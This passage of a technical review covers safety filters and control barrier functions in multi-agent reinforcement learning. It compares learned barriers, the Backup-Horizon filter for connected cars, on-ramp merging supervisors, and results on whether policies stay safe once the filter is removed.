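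Reachability analysis is practical only for systems with few variables, and designing a barrier by hand is difficult for machines such as drones, which must tilt before changing direction. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to act as barriers. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced a version for teams, in which a graph network computes each agent's margin based on its neighbours and nearby obstacles.

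Its successor, *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), trains the barrier together with a policy. Training labels a state as safe if the agents avoid collisions for a set number of steps afterwards, typically 32, and penalises the networks wherever the barrier condition fails. The researchers proved that any function satisfying the graph version of the condition everywhere guarantees safety for a team of any size.

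Training used eight agents and took about three hours, and tests used up to 1,024 agents. In tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98 per cent of agents reached their goals without a collision. With the most realistic drone model, just over 55 per cent did, compared with less than 10 per cent for the earlier version.

Hand-designed filters did worse than GCBF+. Those that solved one joint program were too slow with more than 32 agents. When each agent had its own filter, a rate α of 0.1 kept the agents about as safe as GCBF+ did, but many never reached their goals. A rate of 1 let them move more freely, but they needed more acceleration than they could produce, and collisions increased. GCBF+ was also prone to deadlock in dense crowds, because the simple controller that steers each agent towards its goal cannot resolve deadlocks.

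These results are not a hard guarantee, because the theorem requires the condition to hold in every state, while training checks only a sample of states. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, make this point about learned barriers in general and note that nobody has formally verified the barrier in GCBF+. Garg and colleagues likewise say that learned barriers offer a guarantee in theory but not in practice. After training, GCBF+ runs only the learned policy and no filter checks its actions, so it is not an external supervisor in the strict sense.

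A small error in the barrier condition would be tolerable if its size were known. Gadipudi and colleagues, who use a filter to teach policies that later run without one, proved that for robots that set their velocity directly, the margin cannot fall below −ν/α if it never shrinks more than ν faster than the condition allows. With α = 0.5 per second and an error of at most 0.1 m/s, a robot can come at most 0.2 m closer than the required separation, so the designer can add 0.2 m to that separation. Testing a sample of states does not bound the error, because the largest error may be in a state that the sample missed.

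Software can check some neural barriers over a whole region of states, but existing methods verify a barrier for only one fixed arrangement of obstacles, so engineers have to retrain and verify it again if an obstacle moves. Bhave and Khound describe the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle and prove the conditions under which a barrier verified for that obstacle is also valid for any other. The barrier's inputs must include everything that affects how the relative state changes. For example, a simulated aircraft approaching an obstacle from above can use its engine to slow down, but from below it can slow down only as fast as gravity allows. When Bhave and Khound left out the direction of approach, the barrier could not distinguish these cases, and the aircraft flew into obstacles. With suitable inputs, a learned barrier worked on new maps without retraining. However, they tested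 the required conditions only on samples, so their barrier is not fully verified.

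## How do reward-trained policies fare with and without a supervisor?

A valid supervisor is backed by a proof that agents never collide in the model the proof uses. The proof doesn't cover how often the same agents would collide without the supervisor or how much it slows them down, so researchers measure both by running policies with and without it. Xu and colleagues did this for connected cars, which are automated cars that share data by radio. Their study covers training, first deployment, further training on a new map and a comparison with human drivers.

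### The Backup-Horizon filter

The supervisor, called the Backup-Horizon filter, checks an action by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill right after it. The backup policy is to brake as hard as possible while steering along the middle of the route. A prediction of 26 steps of 0.1 seconds is long enough for every car to stop from 50 km/h, the speed limit in the tests.

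For each pair of vehicles, the filter finds the smallest distance between their outlines during this prediction and subtracts a required clearance of 10 cm. The result is the margin B. It calculates similar margins for the lane boundaries. An action passes if

B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that one step may use up.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary one and λ is 0.5, the value in the main tests. Full braking takes about 8.3 m, so B is roughly the gap minus 8.3 m. At constant speed, B falls by 1 m per step. The filter does not intervene until B falls to 2 m, at a gap of about 10.3 m, and then slows the car gradually. The one-step filter in the earlier braking example did not act until the gap was 5 m, which was too late.

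As in model predictive shielding, the filter always has a safe action, because if the vehicles can all brake safely now, braking always passes the check. With λ = 1, the two methods use the same check, but this filter tries smaller corrections before full braking.

Each vehicle computes its own correction. It broadcasts its state and planned route once per step, so its neighbours can predict its braking path. Suppose the braking paths of two cars leave 4 m to spare at their closest point. With λ = 0.5, the cars may use up 2 m of this in the next step, and a fixed formula divides the 2 m between them. The car approaching the other gets more. If one car follows another at two car lengths, measured between their centres, the follower gets 1.5 m and the leader 0.5 m. Each car can then choose any action that moves its braking path towards the other's by no more than its share, without knowing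 what the other will choose. Like other splits, this rules out some safe joint actions.

The guarantee assumes that vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, that they start in a state from which they can all brake safely, that they all cooperate, and that messages arrive reliably and without delay.

### Thirty policies without a filter

Xu and colleagues first tested how safely policies drove when trained with rewards alone. They simulated 16 vehicles at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection without traffic lights, both modeled on real sites in Aachen, Germany. On each map, they trained five policies with each of three safety rewards. They also rewarded all 30 policies for progress and penalized them for collisions and deadlocks.

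The first safety reward penalised a short time to collision, a common rule of thumb. The second penalised actions that broke a one-step barrier condition, and the third penalised actions that broke the Backup-Horizon condition. The researchers then ran the trained policies without a filter, both on the map they had trained on and on the other map:

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Collisions per km, unseen map | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
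|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

These counts include contact with lane boundaries, and a crash between two vehicles counts twice.

The Backup-Horizon reward is strong evidence that careful reward design improves safety. On the training map, it reduced collisions by 94 per cent compared with the time-to-collision reward, and almost as many vehicles reached their exits. But policies trained with it still collided about once every 20 km on the training map and once every 1.7 km on the unseen map.

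The one-step barrier reward did only slightly better than the time-to-collision reward on the training map, and worse on the unseen one. This qualifies Xu and Alrifaee's earlier finding that the one-step barrier reward outperformed the usual penalties. In that study, it scored 7.2 on average over many settings, against −2.3 for time to collision, but the scores were much closer with the best setting for each reward, at 8.5 and 7.7.

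### Eleven filters on the same policies

Xu and colleagues took ten unfinished policies, saved after 100 of the 500 rounds of training with the time-to-collision reward, so that the filters would have more to correct. They ran them without a filter and with each of 11 filters. Each version drove for 60 simulated minutes, 30 of them on maps the policies had not trained on.

The table shows the main results. A run "lost the guarantee" if it passed through at least one state from which the backup manoeuvre would have broken a safety margin. A "fallback" is a switch from the policy's action, or a corrected version of it, to the backup manoeuvre.

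| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Four published one-step designs | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 each | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Earlier backup barrier filter | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
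| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon, simplified vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| Backup-Horizon, one central filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filters failed because they looked only a short way ahead, not because most of them also simplified the shapes of vehicles or lanes. The researchers tested this by changing one part of their own filter at a time. The vehicles collided 0.61 times per km with exact shapes and a one-step condition, but never with simplified shapes and a prediction until standstill. Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter's optimisation problem had become infeasible.

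Another variant kept the long prediction but limited each car separately to half of the permitted loss of margin. It lost the guarantee in 4 of the 60 runs because the split did not account for how the two cars' movements interact within a step. Neither this variant nor the earlier backup filter had any collisions, which shows that a filter can lose its guarantee without causing a collision in testing.

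The filters that prevented all collisions also got more vehicles to their exits, mainly because the simulator resets a vehicle after a collision and sends it on a new route. Frequent fallbacks reduced throughput only slightly in this test, as model predictive shielding switched to the backup about 20 times as often as the Backup-Horizon filter, but almost as many vehicles reached their exits. Setting λ to 0.1 was as safe as 0.5 but more cautious, and it reduced throughput from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles per second.

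The central filter was no safer than separate filters on each vehicle, and it took much longer to compute. With 20 or more vehicles, it needed more than the 100 milliseconds available per step. When each vehicle ran its own filter, the average computation time rose only from 3.3 milliseconds with 2 vehicles to 8.0 with 50, because each vehicle considers only the neighbours it could reach before stopping.

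The absence of collisions under the Backup-Horizon filter was expected because, as in the shield experiments, the simulator matched the supervisor's model. The failures of the one-step filters are more informative, since these filters controlled the same policies in the same simulator. The researchers also tuned each competing filter, choosing the setting with the best throughput among those nearly as safe as the safest. But they were testing their own design on maps and policies they had chosen.

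### Training with the filter switched on

A policy that performs badly on a new map can train there, but without a filter it has to collide to learn. Xu and colleagues therefore continued training the ten unfinished policies with a filter. Each policy trained separately on each map, which gave 20 runs per method. In the filtered runs, a vehicle also lost reward in proportion to how much the filter changed its speed and steering.

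| Method during further training | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Backup-Horizon filter | 0 | 0.04 |

Before this training, the policies had 0.89 collisions per km without a filter, so training with the Backup-Horizon filter reduced the rate by about 95 per cent. Throughput rose from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the policies did not become safer by standing still. They also relied less on the filter when it was on. It changed 6.1 per cent of their actions, down from 13.7 per cent, and fallbacks fell from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle steps.

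Policies trained with the Backup-Horizon reward and no filter ended up about as safe as those trained with it, but had 0.96 collisions per km during training. In this test, the filter's main advantage over the best reward was therefore preventing collisions during training. Even the safest policies collided occasionally once the filter was off.

### A comparison with human drivers

The last test used drone recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles, which covered a total of 115 km at the same roundabout. A simulated vehicle of the same size replaced each one, entering at the same time and speed and following the same route. Ten of the further-trained policies drove the simulated vehicles with the filter on.

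No vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary. The median trip took 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers, and about 90 per cent of the average time saved came before the vehicles joined the ring. Only 2.0 per cent of the simulated vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8 per cent of the human-driven ones. The policies had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers reached an even chance at 3.89 seconds.

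Part of this advantage comes from different rules. Human drivers have to give way to vehicles already in the roundabout, but the filter allows any entry it can show to be safe. In one scene, a circulating vehicle braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. The simulated vehicles also knew each other's routes, which human drivers have to guess. The simulated vehicles gave a rougher ride, with median jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, about four times as high.

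The policies were never tested alongside human drivers, because the researchers had replaced every vehicle. The researchers also left out recordings with pedestrians or cyclists. The distance was short for a safety test. Even if each of the ten policies drove the full 115 km, the absence of collisions would rule out only collision rates above about one per 380 km, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Merging among simulated human drivers

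Mixed traffic is harder because a supervisor can't control the human drivers and has to predict them. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, developed an early supervisor for this case. Up to six automated vehicles shared a motorway and its slip road with up to five simulated human drivers. Every 0.2 seconds, each automated vehicle chose to change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The supervisor then checked the vehicles in order of urgency:

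1. It gives priority to vehicles on the slip road, especially those near its end, and to vehicles close behind another.
2. For the most urgent vehicle, it predicts several steps ahead. It assumes that human drivers follow standard driver models and that the other automated vehicles repeat their last action.
3. If two predicted paths come too close, it replaces the vehicle's action with the one that leaves the largest predicted safety margin.
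4. It treats this vehicle's path as settled and moves on to the next vehicle.

For six vehicles, the supervisor considers at most 30 individual actions instead of 15,625 joint ones. It needs a roadside station that can observe the traffic and communicate with every automated vehicle.

The results in the densest traffic depended on how far ahead the supervisor looked:

| Look-ahead | Collision rate | Average speed |
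|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.16 | 21.7 m/s |
| 3 steps | 0.14 | 22.5 m/s |
| 6 steps | 0.03 | 22.6 m/s |
| 7 to 9 steps | 0 | 22.6 to 23.0 m/s |
| 10 steps | 0.03 | 22.5 m/s |
| 12 or 14 steps | 0.05 | 21.3 to 21.8 m/s |

Chen and colleagues explain that a short prediction can leave the vehicle with no safe action a few steps later, while errors in predicting the human drivers build up over a long one. The supervisor clearly helps, but the best prediction length is less certain. Each rate appears to come from 90 test runs, so a rate of 0.03 means about three runs with a collision. Even a result of no collisions would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in 30.

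The supervisor was active during both training and testing, so the comparison combines its effect on what the vehicles learned with its direct effect during testing. The supervisor also doesn't guarantee safety. If every action looks dangerous, it picks the least dangerous one. Its predictions use the same driver models that control the simulated humans, apart from some random noise, so real drivers would be harder to predict.

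The supervisor was probably on during the study's penalty test, so the test probably doesn't show that a large penalty is enough on its own. In medium traffic, the collision rate in this test was 0.1 with a penalty weight of 10 and zero with weights of 100 or more. But in a later comparison, vehicles with a weight of 200 and no supervisor had a collision rate of 0.07 and an average speed of 20.30 m/s. The penalty test reported a speed of 24.08 m/s for the same weight, exactly the figure for vehicles with an eight-step supervisor.

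### Later work on lane changes

Lenka and Bouroche (2023), in *Safe Lane-Changing in CAVs Using External Safety Supervisors*, asked whether other supervisors could do this job. Like ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, they argued that a penalty can't prevent unsafe actions during learning. But none of the four types of supervisor they reviewed met all their requirements, which included handling mixed traffic, working with a finite list of actions, and not needing to know unsafe states or backup policies in advance. The last requirement makes safety hard to guarantee, since a supervisor needs some model of what is unsafe.

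Later work from the same university met some of these requirements and gave up others. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) let the policy choose from a finite list of manoeuvres and applied a barrier filter to the resulting speed commands. The filter keeps each vehicle at least half a second behind the one ahead. A separate rule permits a lane change only if the gaps to the vehicles in front and behind in the new lane are large enough, and it steers the vehicle back if a gap closes midway.

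Over 100 test episodes, vehicles using Chen and colleagues' learning method without a supervisor crashed 6.3 times on average in light traffic and 5 times in moderate traffic. Supervised vehicles using this design never crashed. They were slightly faster than the unsupervised vehicles in light traffic (28.4 m/s against 27.7) and slightly slower in moderate traffic (26.5 m/s against 27.3).

These tests involved at most eight vehicles, all automated and with perfect communication. Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic because it might offer too few chances for a safe lane change, but a supervisor would probably reduce progress most there. Their optimisation problem contains a penalised slack variable, so it can return a speed that breaks the safety condition.

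A supervisor can also take over a safety rule from the reward unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), vehicles learned to join a platoon, a group of automated vehicles driving close together. Without a penalty for risky manoeuvres, they had relatively high collision rates in heavy traffic. A supervisor then enforced the limits used in that penalty, for example by allowing a lane change only if the time to collision was at least two seconds. Vehicles trained with PPO still joined the platoon in at least 96.8 per cent of attempts in denser traffic.

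Many systems combine several safeguards, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026), three learning methods had no collisions in 100 test episodes. All three used collision penalties, a mask that blocked risky lane changes, a controller that kept a safe distance, and a central arbiter that stopped two automated vehicles from taking the same gap. The result suggests that the combination works but doesn't show whether penalties alone would have prevented collisions.

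### Tests outside driving

In other tasks, supervisors did not always outperform methods that build safety into training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, simulated agents that had to spread out to cover a set of landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge of the area. They trained a policy with MAPPO and froze it. They then trained a second network to imitate the corrections of a barrier filter, and added the network's output to the policy's actions.

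| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MAPPO with the learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO, which limits violations during training | 2.3% | 72.7% |

According to the abstract, the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", but its measured violation rate was 3.3 per cent. Violations are unsurprising because the network only approximates the filter and nothing checks its output. MACPO, which had no supervisor, reached fewer landmarks but had slightly fewer violations, though the difference in violations is within the reported variation. Deng and colleagues' method therefore balanced safety and performance better, but did not guarantee safety. The exact meaning of the percentages is unclear because the paper defines the violation rate as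 one minus the arrival rate, which does not match its figures.

Rewards can be a misleading way to compare policies with and without a supervisor. The power-grid study *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compared MADDPG plus a safety layer, which corrects actions that would cause unsafe voltages, with versions of MADDPG and MAPPO that had a voltage penalty in the reward instead. The version with the safety layer consistently earned higher rewards and settled after about 600 training episodes. But part of this advantage is automatic, because the safety layer corrects violations before they can incur the penalty. Reporting the task reward separately from the penalty would show whether the agents had also become better at managing energy.

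Tests on physical machines have been much smaller. In Choi and colleagues' three-drone flights, training with the filter changed the speed but not the safety. Gadipudi and colleagues flew groups of three and five drones using policies trained with a filter but flown without one. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

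## What do agents learn under a supervisor, and can it be removed?

A joint barrier filter becomes harder to run as a team grows, so designers would like to use it during training and then remove it. The junction game shows how this can go wrong. When a shield turns (go, go) into (go, yield), a team of two identical cars earns the most if both always propose "go", as described earlier. Without the shield, cars following the same policies collide every time they meet.

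In this example, training taught the cars the best policy for a junction with a shield, but that policy is the most dangerous one if the shield is removed.

### Different proposals, same result

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. Suppose a barrier filter lets a robot approach an obstacle at no more than 0.5 m/s. Whether the robot proposes 0.6 m/s or 2 m/s, the filter reduces its speed to 0.5 m/s. The robot ends up in the same place with the same reward, so it cannot learn from the outcome that 0.6 m/s was nearly safe and 2 m/s was reckless.

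Many algorithms train a critic to estimate the value of each action, then shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Markgraf and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals that the filter corrects to the same action. The estimates therefore don't change as these proposals move closer to the safe actions, so training doesn't push the policy in that direction. In a simulated drone task, 50 updates without a filter brought the policy to the best action, which was also safe. With the filter, the policy got stuck on an unsafe proposal, which the filter corrected to a safe action that was not the best one.

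A real critic is a neural network with some error, so its estimates are never exactly flat. The error can help by giving the policy a slope to follow. It can also make the critic's estimate higher for an unsafe proposal than for a safe one. This does little harm while the filter corrects the unsafe proposal, but once the filter is removed, the robot carries it out.

Designers can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, so that the critic evaluates only safe actions. But the filter still converts proposals of 2 m/s and 1.9 m/s to the same output, 0.5 m/s, so the policy gets no training signal to prefer one over the other. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, this aliasing harmed the last-layer design more than the usual one, although extra penalty terms could make the two perform about equally well.

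A filter also limits which states the agents visit. If it prevents every collision, the training data contain few of the states that come just before one, and the agents get little practice at escaping from them. Without the filter, a few small errors can lead the agents into those states.

### An early sign in the game of Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues observed the effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake (*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making its opponent crash. At each crossing, a version of their earlier online shield blocked any turn whose collision risk was above a threshold. In some training runs, the snake also lost 100 points for every blocked turn.

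Each trained snake then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, penalty for blocked turns | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, penalty for blocked turns | 741 | 925 |

The shielded snakes had earned more reward during training, but they crashed more often than the unshielded one when they had to play without the shield. Penalising blocked turns narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was unclear because it came too early, on turns that might lead to a crash several moves later. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. These were small networks playing one game, but the same pattern appeared in later experiments with robots.

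### Charging agents for corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If u is the proposed action and u_safe the corrected one, the reward r becomes

r − w‖u − u_safe‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, the robot in the earlier example loses 0.01 for proposing 0.6 m/s and 2.25 for proposing 2 m/s, so it can now learn that the second proposal is worse.

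Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that this squared penalty worked best of those they tried on a small drone. Unlike a collision penalty, it applies before anything goes wrong. They argue that an optimal policy would never need correcting, because it could propose the safe action itself and avoid the penalty. But they warn that training isn't guaranteed to produce such a policy and that an agent may come to depend on the filter, which they accept because they keep the filter on.

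The argument about optimal policies also breaks down for a team whose members choose independently. Suppose the identical cars at the junction each propose "go" with probability p and lose w whenever the shield has to intervene. The expected team reward is

1 − (1 − p)² − wp² = 2p − (1 + w)p²,

which is highest at p = 1/(1 + w). With w = 9, each car proposes "go" one time in ten. The shield still has to intervene at one meeting in a hundred, and without it the cars would collide at that rate. The penalty also makes them hesitant. Even with the shield on, a car now crosses at only 19 per cent of meetings, compared with every meeting when corrections were free.

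Penalties work much better for a single robot. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. Their method uses a barrier filter during training and adds a safety reward with two parts. One part penalises proposals that break the barrier condition, and the other penalises the distance between the proposal and the filter's correction. They then measured success in 1,000 new environments:

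| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

As in Snake, an agent trained with a supervisor did worse once it was removed than an agent trained without one. The safety reward recovered most of the lost performance, and it worked almost as well alone as with the filter. The combination had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement, succeeding 91.7 per cent of the time compared with 87.6 per cent for the safety reward alone. The filter also kept the robot from colliding during training.

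Yang and colleagues used the same method to train a humanoid robot, which then ran without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its operator steered it toward them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often it fails.

In traffic, further training with the Backup-Horizon filter and a penalty for corrections also made cars much safer when driving without it. The cars had first trained without a filter, and the collisions they had then may have helped.

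### Training a team to do without its filter

Gadipudi and colleagues set out to train teams that need no filter after training. Their simulated robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side, so they meet among the obstacles in the middle. A joint barrier filter corrects their actions during training. Afterwards, each robot chooses its own actions from what it observes.

The researchers first tried soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. In the hardest setting, with four obstacles and three robots that set their acceleration, the robots never collided while training with the filter on. When the researchers switched it off, the robots collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes.

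To deal with aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning (IQL). SAC trains the policy to propose actions with high estimated values, including unsafe ones whose real effects were never observed. IQL estimates values only for actions that the robots carried out, all of which had passed through the filter. It then trains the policy to imitate only these filtered actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected.

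This does not supply the missing near-collision states, so the researchers created them by editing recorded scenes to place robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot, and heading towards it. A simple controller then proposed driving to the goal, the filter corrected the proposal, and the policy learned to copy the corrected action. This method, called filter distillation, is safe because the filter only has to calculate its correction for these states, without any robot entering them.

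The next table shows what each remedy contributed. The researchers trained every policy with three robots, then tested it without a filter, both in the original setting and with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
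| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

With three robots, learning from executed actions prevented most collisions, which supports the aliasing explanation. But distillation improved safety more, and on its own it was the safest method with 16 robots. Learning from rewards mainly helped more robots reach their goals in the larger team. When distillation had a fifth of its usual weight, 97.9 per cent of robots reached their goals in the three-robot setting, and there were still no collisions. But with 16 robots, the same policies led to collisions in 36 per cent of episodes.

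### How safe the unfiltered teams were

The full method had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes when robots could observe only what was within 2.5 or 3 m, though only 1,200 of these episodes involved more than one robot. Robots that could observe the whole scene collided in up to 8.3 per cent of episodes. In the hardest settings, they tried to cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, while the robots with a limited view waited. Because they waited, 4 to 6 per cent fewer of the robots with a limited view reached their goals.

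The policies also worked in larger teams without retraining. With two obstacles, teams of up to eight acceleration-controlled robots had no collisions. With random starting points and goals, fewer than 1 per cent of episodes had a collision in teams of up to 16 robots, and 3.3 per cent did in teams of 20. Each robot needed 0.6 milliseconds to choose an action, whatever the size of the team.

Adding obstacles caused more trouble than adding robots. One policy, which observed the whole scene, was trained with three robots and eight obstacles and collided in 98 per cent of episodes. This was a single training run, but it shows that the method can fail badly even in the setting used for training.

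Gadipudi and colleagues also adapted CBF-RL to teams. It was as safe as their own method for one velocity-controlled robot, but three acceleration-controlled robots trained with it collided in 23 to 67 per cent of episodes. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals, even with the filter on. The researchers explain that the safety reward discourages robots from approaching anything, but every route through a crowded crossing requires them to approach something. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CBF-RL, because the researchers paired it with SAC instead of its original learning algorithm and chose the penalty weight by testing three values in one training run each.

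### From training loss to safety margin

Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a link between the distillation loss, which measures how well the policy copies the filter, and the safety of the policy without the filter. It has three steps:

1. The loss L limits the average distance e between the policy's joint action and the filter's. For n robots with maximum control u_max, the mean of e² is at most n·u_max²·L.
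2. This distance limits ν, the amount by which the policy breaks the barrier condition. If the filter's own action satisfies the condition, ν is at most e for an obstacle and √2·e for a pair of robots.
3. The violation limits how far the safety margin can fall, which is the −ν/α limit described earlier. Old violations fade over time, so small errors do not add up to a large one.

The weak point is that training measures an average over sampled states, while the last step needs a limit on ν in every state the robots visit. The researchers therefore derived a limit on the probability of a collision. If the filter keeps a spare clearance ρ, the probability that a given pair or obstacle is in collision at a given step is at most

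C · E[ν²]/(αρ)².

The number C measures how well the training states cover the states that the robots reach later. If C is 2, for example, the robots can visit any kind of state at most twice as often as training sampled it.

For pairs of velocity-controlled robots, the settings were α = 3 per second and ρ = 0.2 m. If the typical (root-mean-square) violation is 0.05 m/s and C is 1, the bound is 0.05²/0.6², or about 0.7 per cent per step. The bound for a whole run is the sum of the bounds for its steps. This sum passes 100 per cent after about 145 steps, or just over seven seconds, and is uninformative from then on. A five-robot policy with a violation of about this size collided in only 0.7 per cent of test episodes, so the bound is far too loose to certify it.

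The proof also applies only to robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that set their acceleration, errors between control steps can use up most of the spare clearance, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests instead.

The loss is still useful as a warning. Across 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, a higher loss usually went with more collisions (rank correlation 0.86). The policy that failed with eight obstacles had a loss of 0.327, compared with 0.012 for the five-robot policy. A designer could have seen from the loss that the failed policy was not ready to run without a filter.

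### When the supervisor stays

Oh and colleagues proved that training behind a supervisor need not reduce agents' performance, even if the supervisor distorts what they learn. Their theorem requires the supervisor to be a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which failure is avoidable. Training must start inside this set, rewards must be bounded, and the environment's rules must not change. Under these conditions, learning algorithms that normally converge also converge behind the filter. A policy within ε of the best possible reward behind the filter is also within ε of the reward of the best policy that never fails, provided that the same filter stays on.

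The theorem holds mainly because a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and blocks unsafe ones, so the agent can carry out every safe policy and no others. The best reward it can achieve is therefore that of the best safe policy. Aliasing does not affect this result, because two proposals that receive the same correction produce the same behaviour while the filter is in place. The theorem is compatible with the 98.3 per cent collision rate because it covers a policy together with its filter, not the policy alone.

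Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles inside a walled area. Before each action, one filter used a simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely. It prevented every violation in five training runs per task, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of SAC without a filter. A second filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations but fewer than the methods without a filter.

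The theorem applies directly to a central controller, but not to an agent that learns alongside others, because the rules of that agent's environment keep changing. Local shields and split barrier filters are also not perfect in this sense. They rule out some safe joint actions, so agents may lose reward under them. Finally, the theorem describes the end result of a convergent algorithm, but practical algorithms can get stuck before reaching it, as in Markgraf and colleagues' drone example.

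*FAITH* (2026) applies the same principle with a learned filter. Its task reward contains no safety term, and the policy and filter stay together after training.

### Competing behind a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two competing robots. If both have perfect filters, any Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both robots are restricted to safe policies. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could make the same switch in the filtered game, because its filter would leave the new actions unchanged. The original pair of policies would then not have been an equilibrium of the filtered game.

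They tested this with four-legged robots on a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, where each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the robots to play with the filter on and kept it on for the matches. These robots won 76.5 per cent of their games against eight alternatives, the best of which won 56.0 per cent.

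Four of the alternatives had trained without the filter and received it only for the matches. This made them safer but not much better at the game. For a Lagrangian method, for example, the share of games without a safety violation rose from 69.1 to 91.5 per cent, but the win rate rose only from 37.2 to 44.6 per cent. In another version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter late reduced the strongest alternative's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

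A policy can therefore perform worse when designers add a supervisor as well as when they remove one. The snake trained without a shield was an exception, because it won about as many games as the others when it was given one. The shield only blocked some of the few turns available to the snake, which probably disrupted its play less than repeated joint corrections disrupt a robot's walking.

The robots that trained with the filter still broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of their games, because the filter was an imperfect, learned approximation. Against a human opponent, they succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker, with two safety violations, and in 7 of 10 as defender, with one. Wu and colleagues leave open what can be proved about imperfect filters.

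### What removal gives up

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a supervisor's guarantee covers the corrected actions, so it does not extend to the policy once the supervisor is removed. The evidence for safety must then come from tests. After 1,200 multi-robot episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as one in 400 episodes, at 95 per cent confidence, and this bound applies only to scenes like those tested. The only contact in Gadipudi and colleagues' 18 drone flights happened when two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other, with no supervisor running to check its commands.

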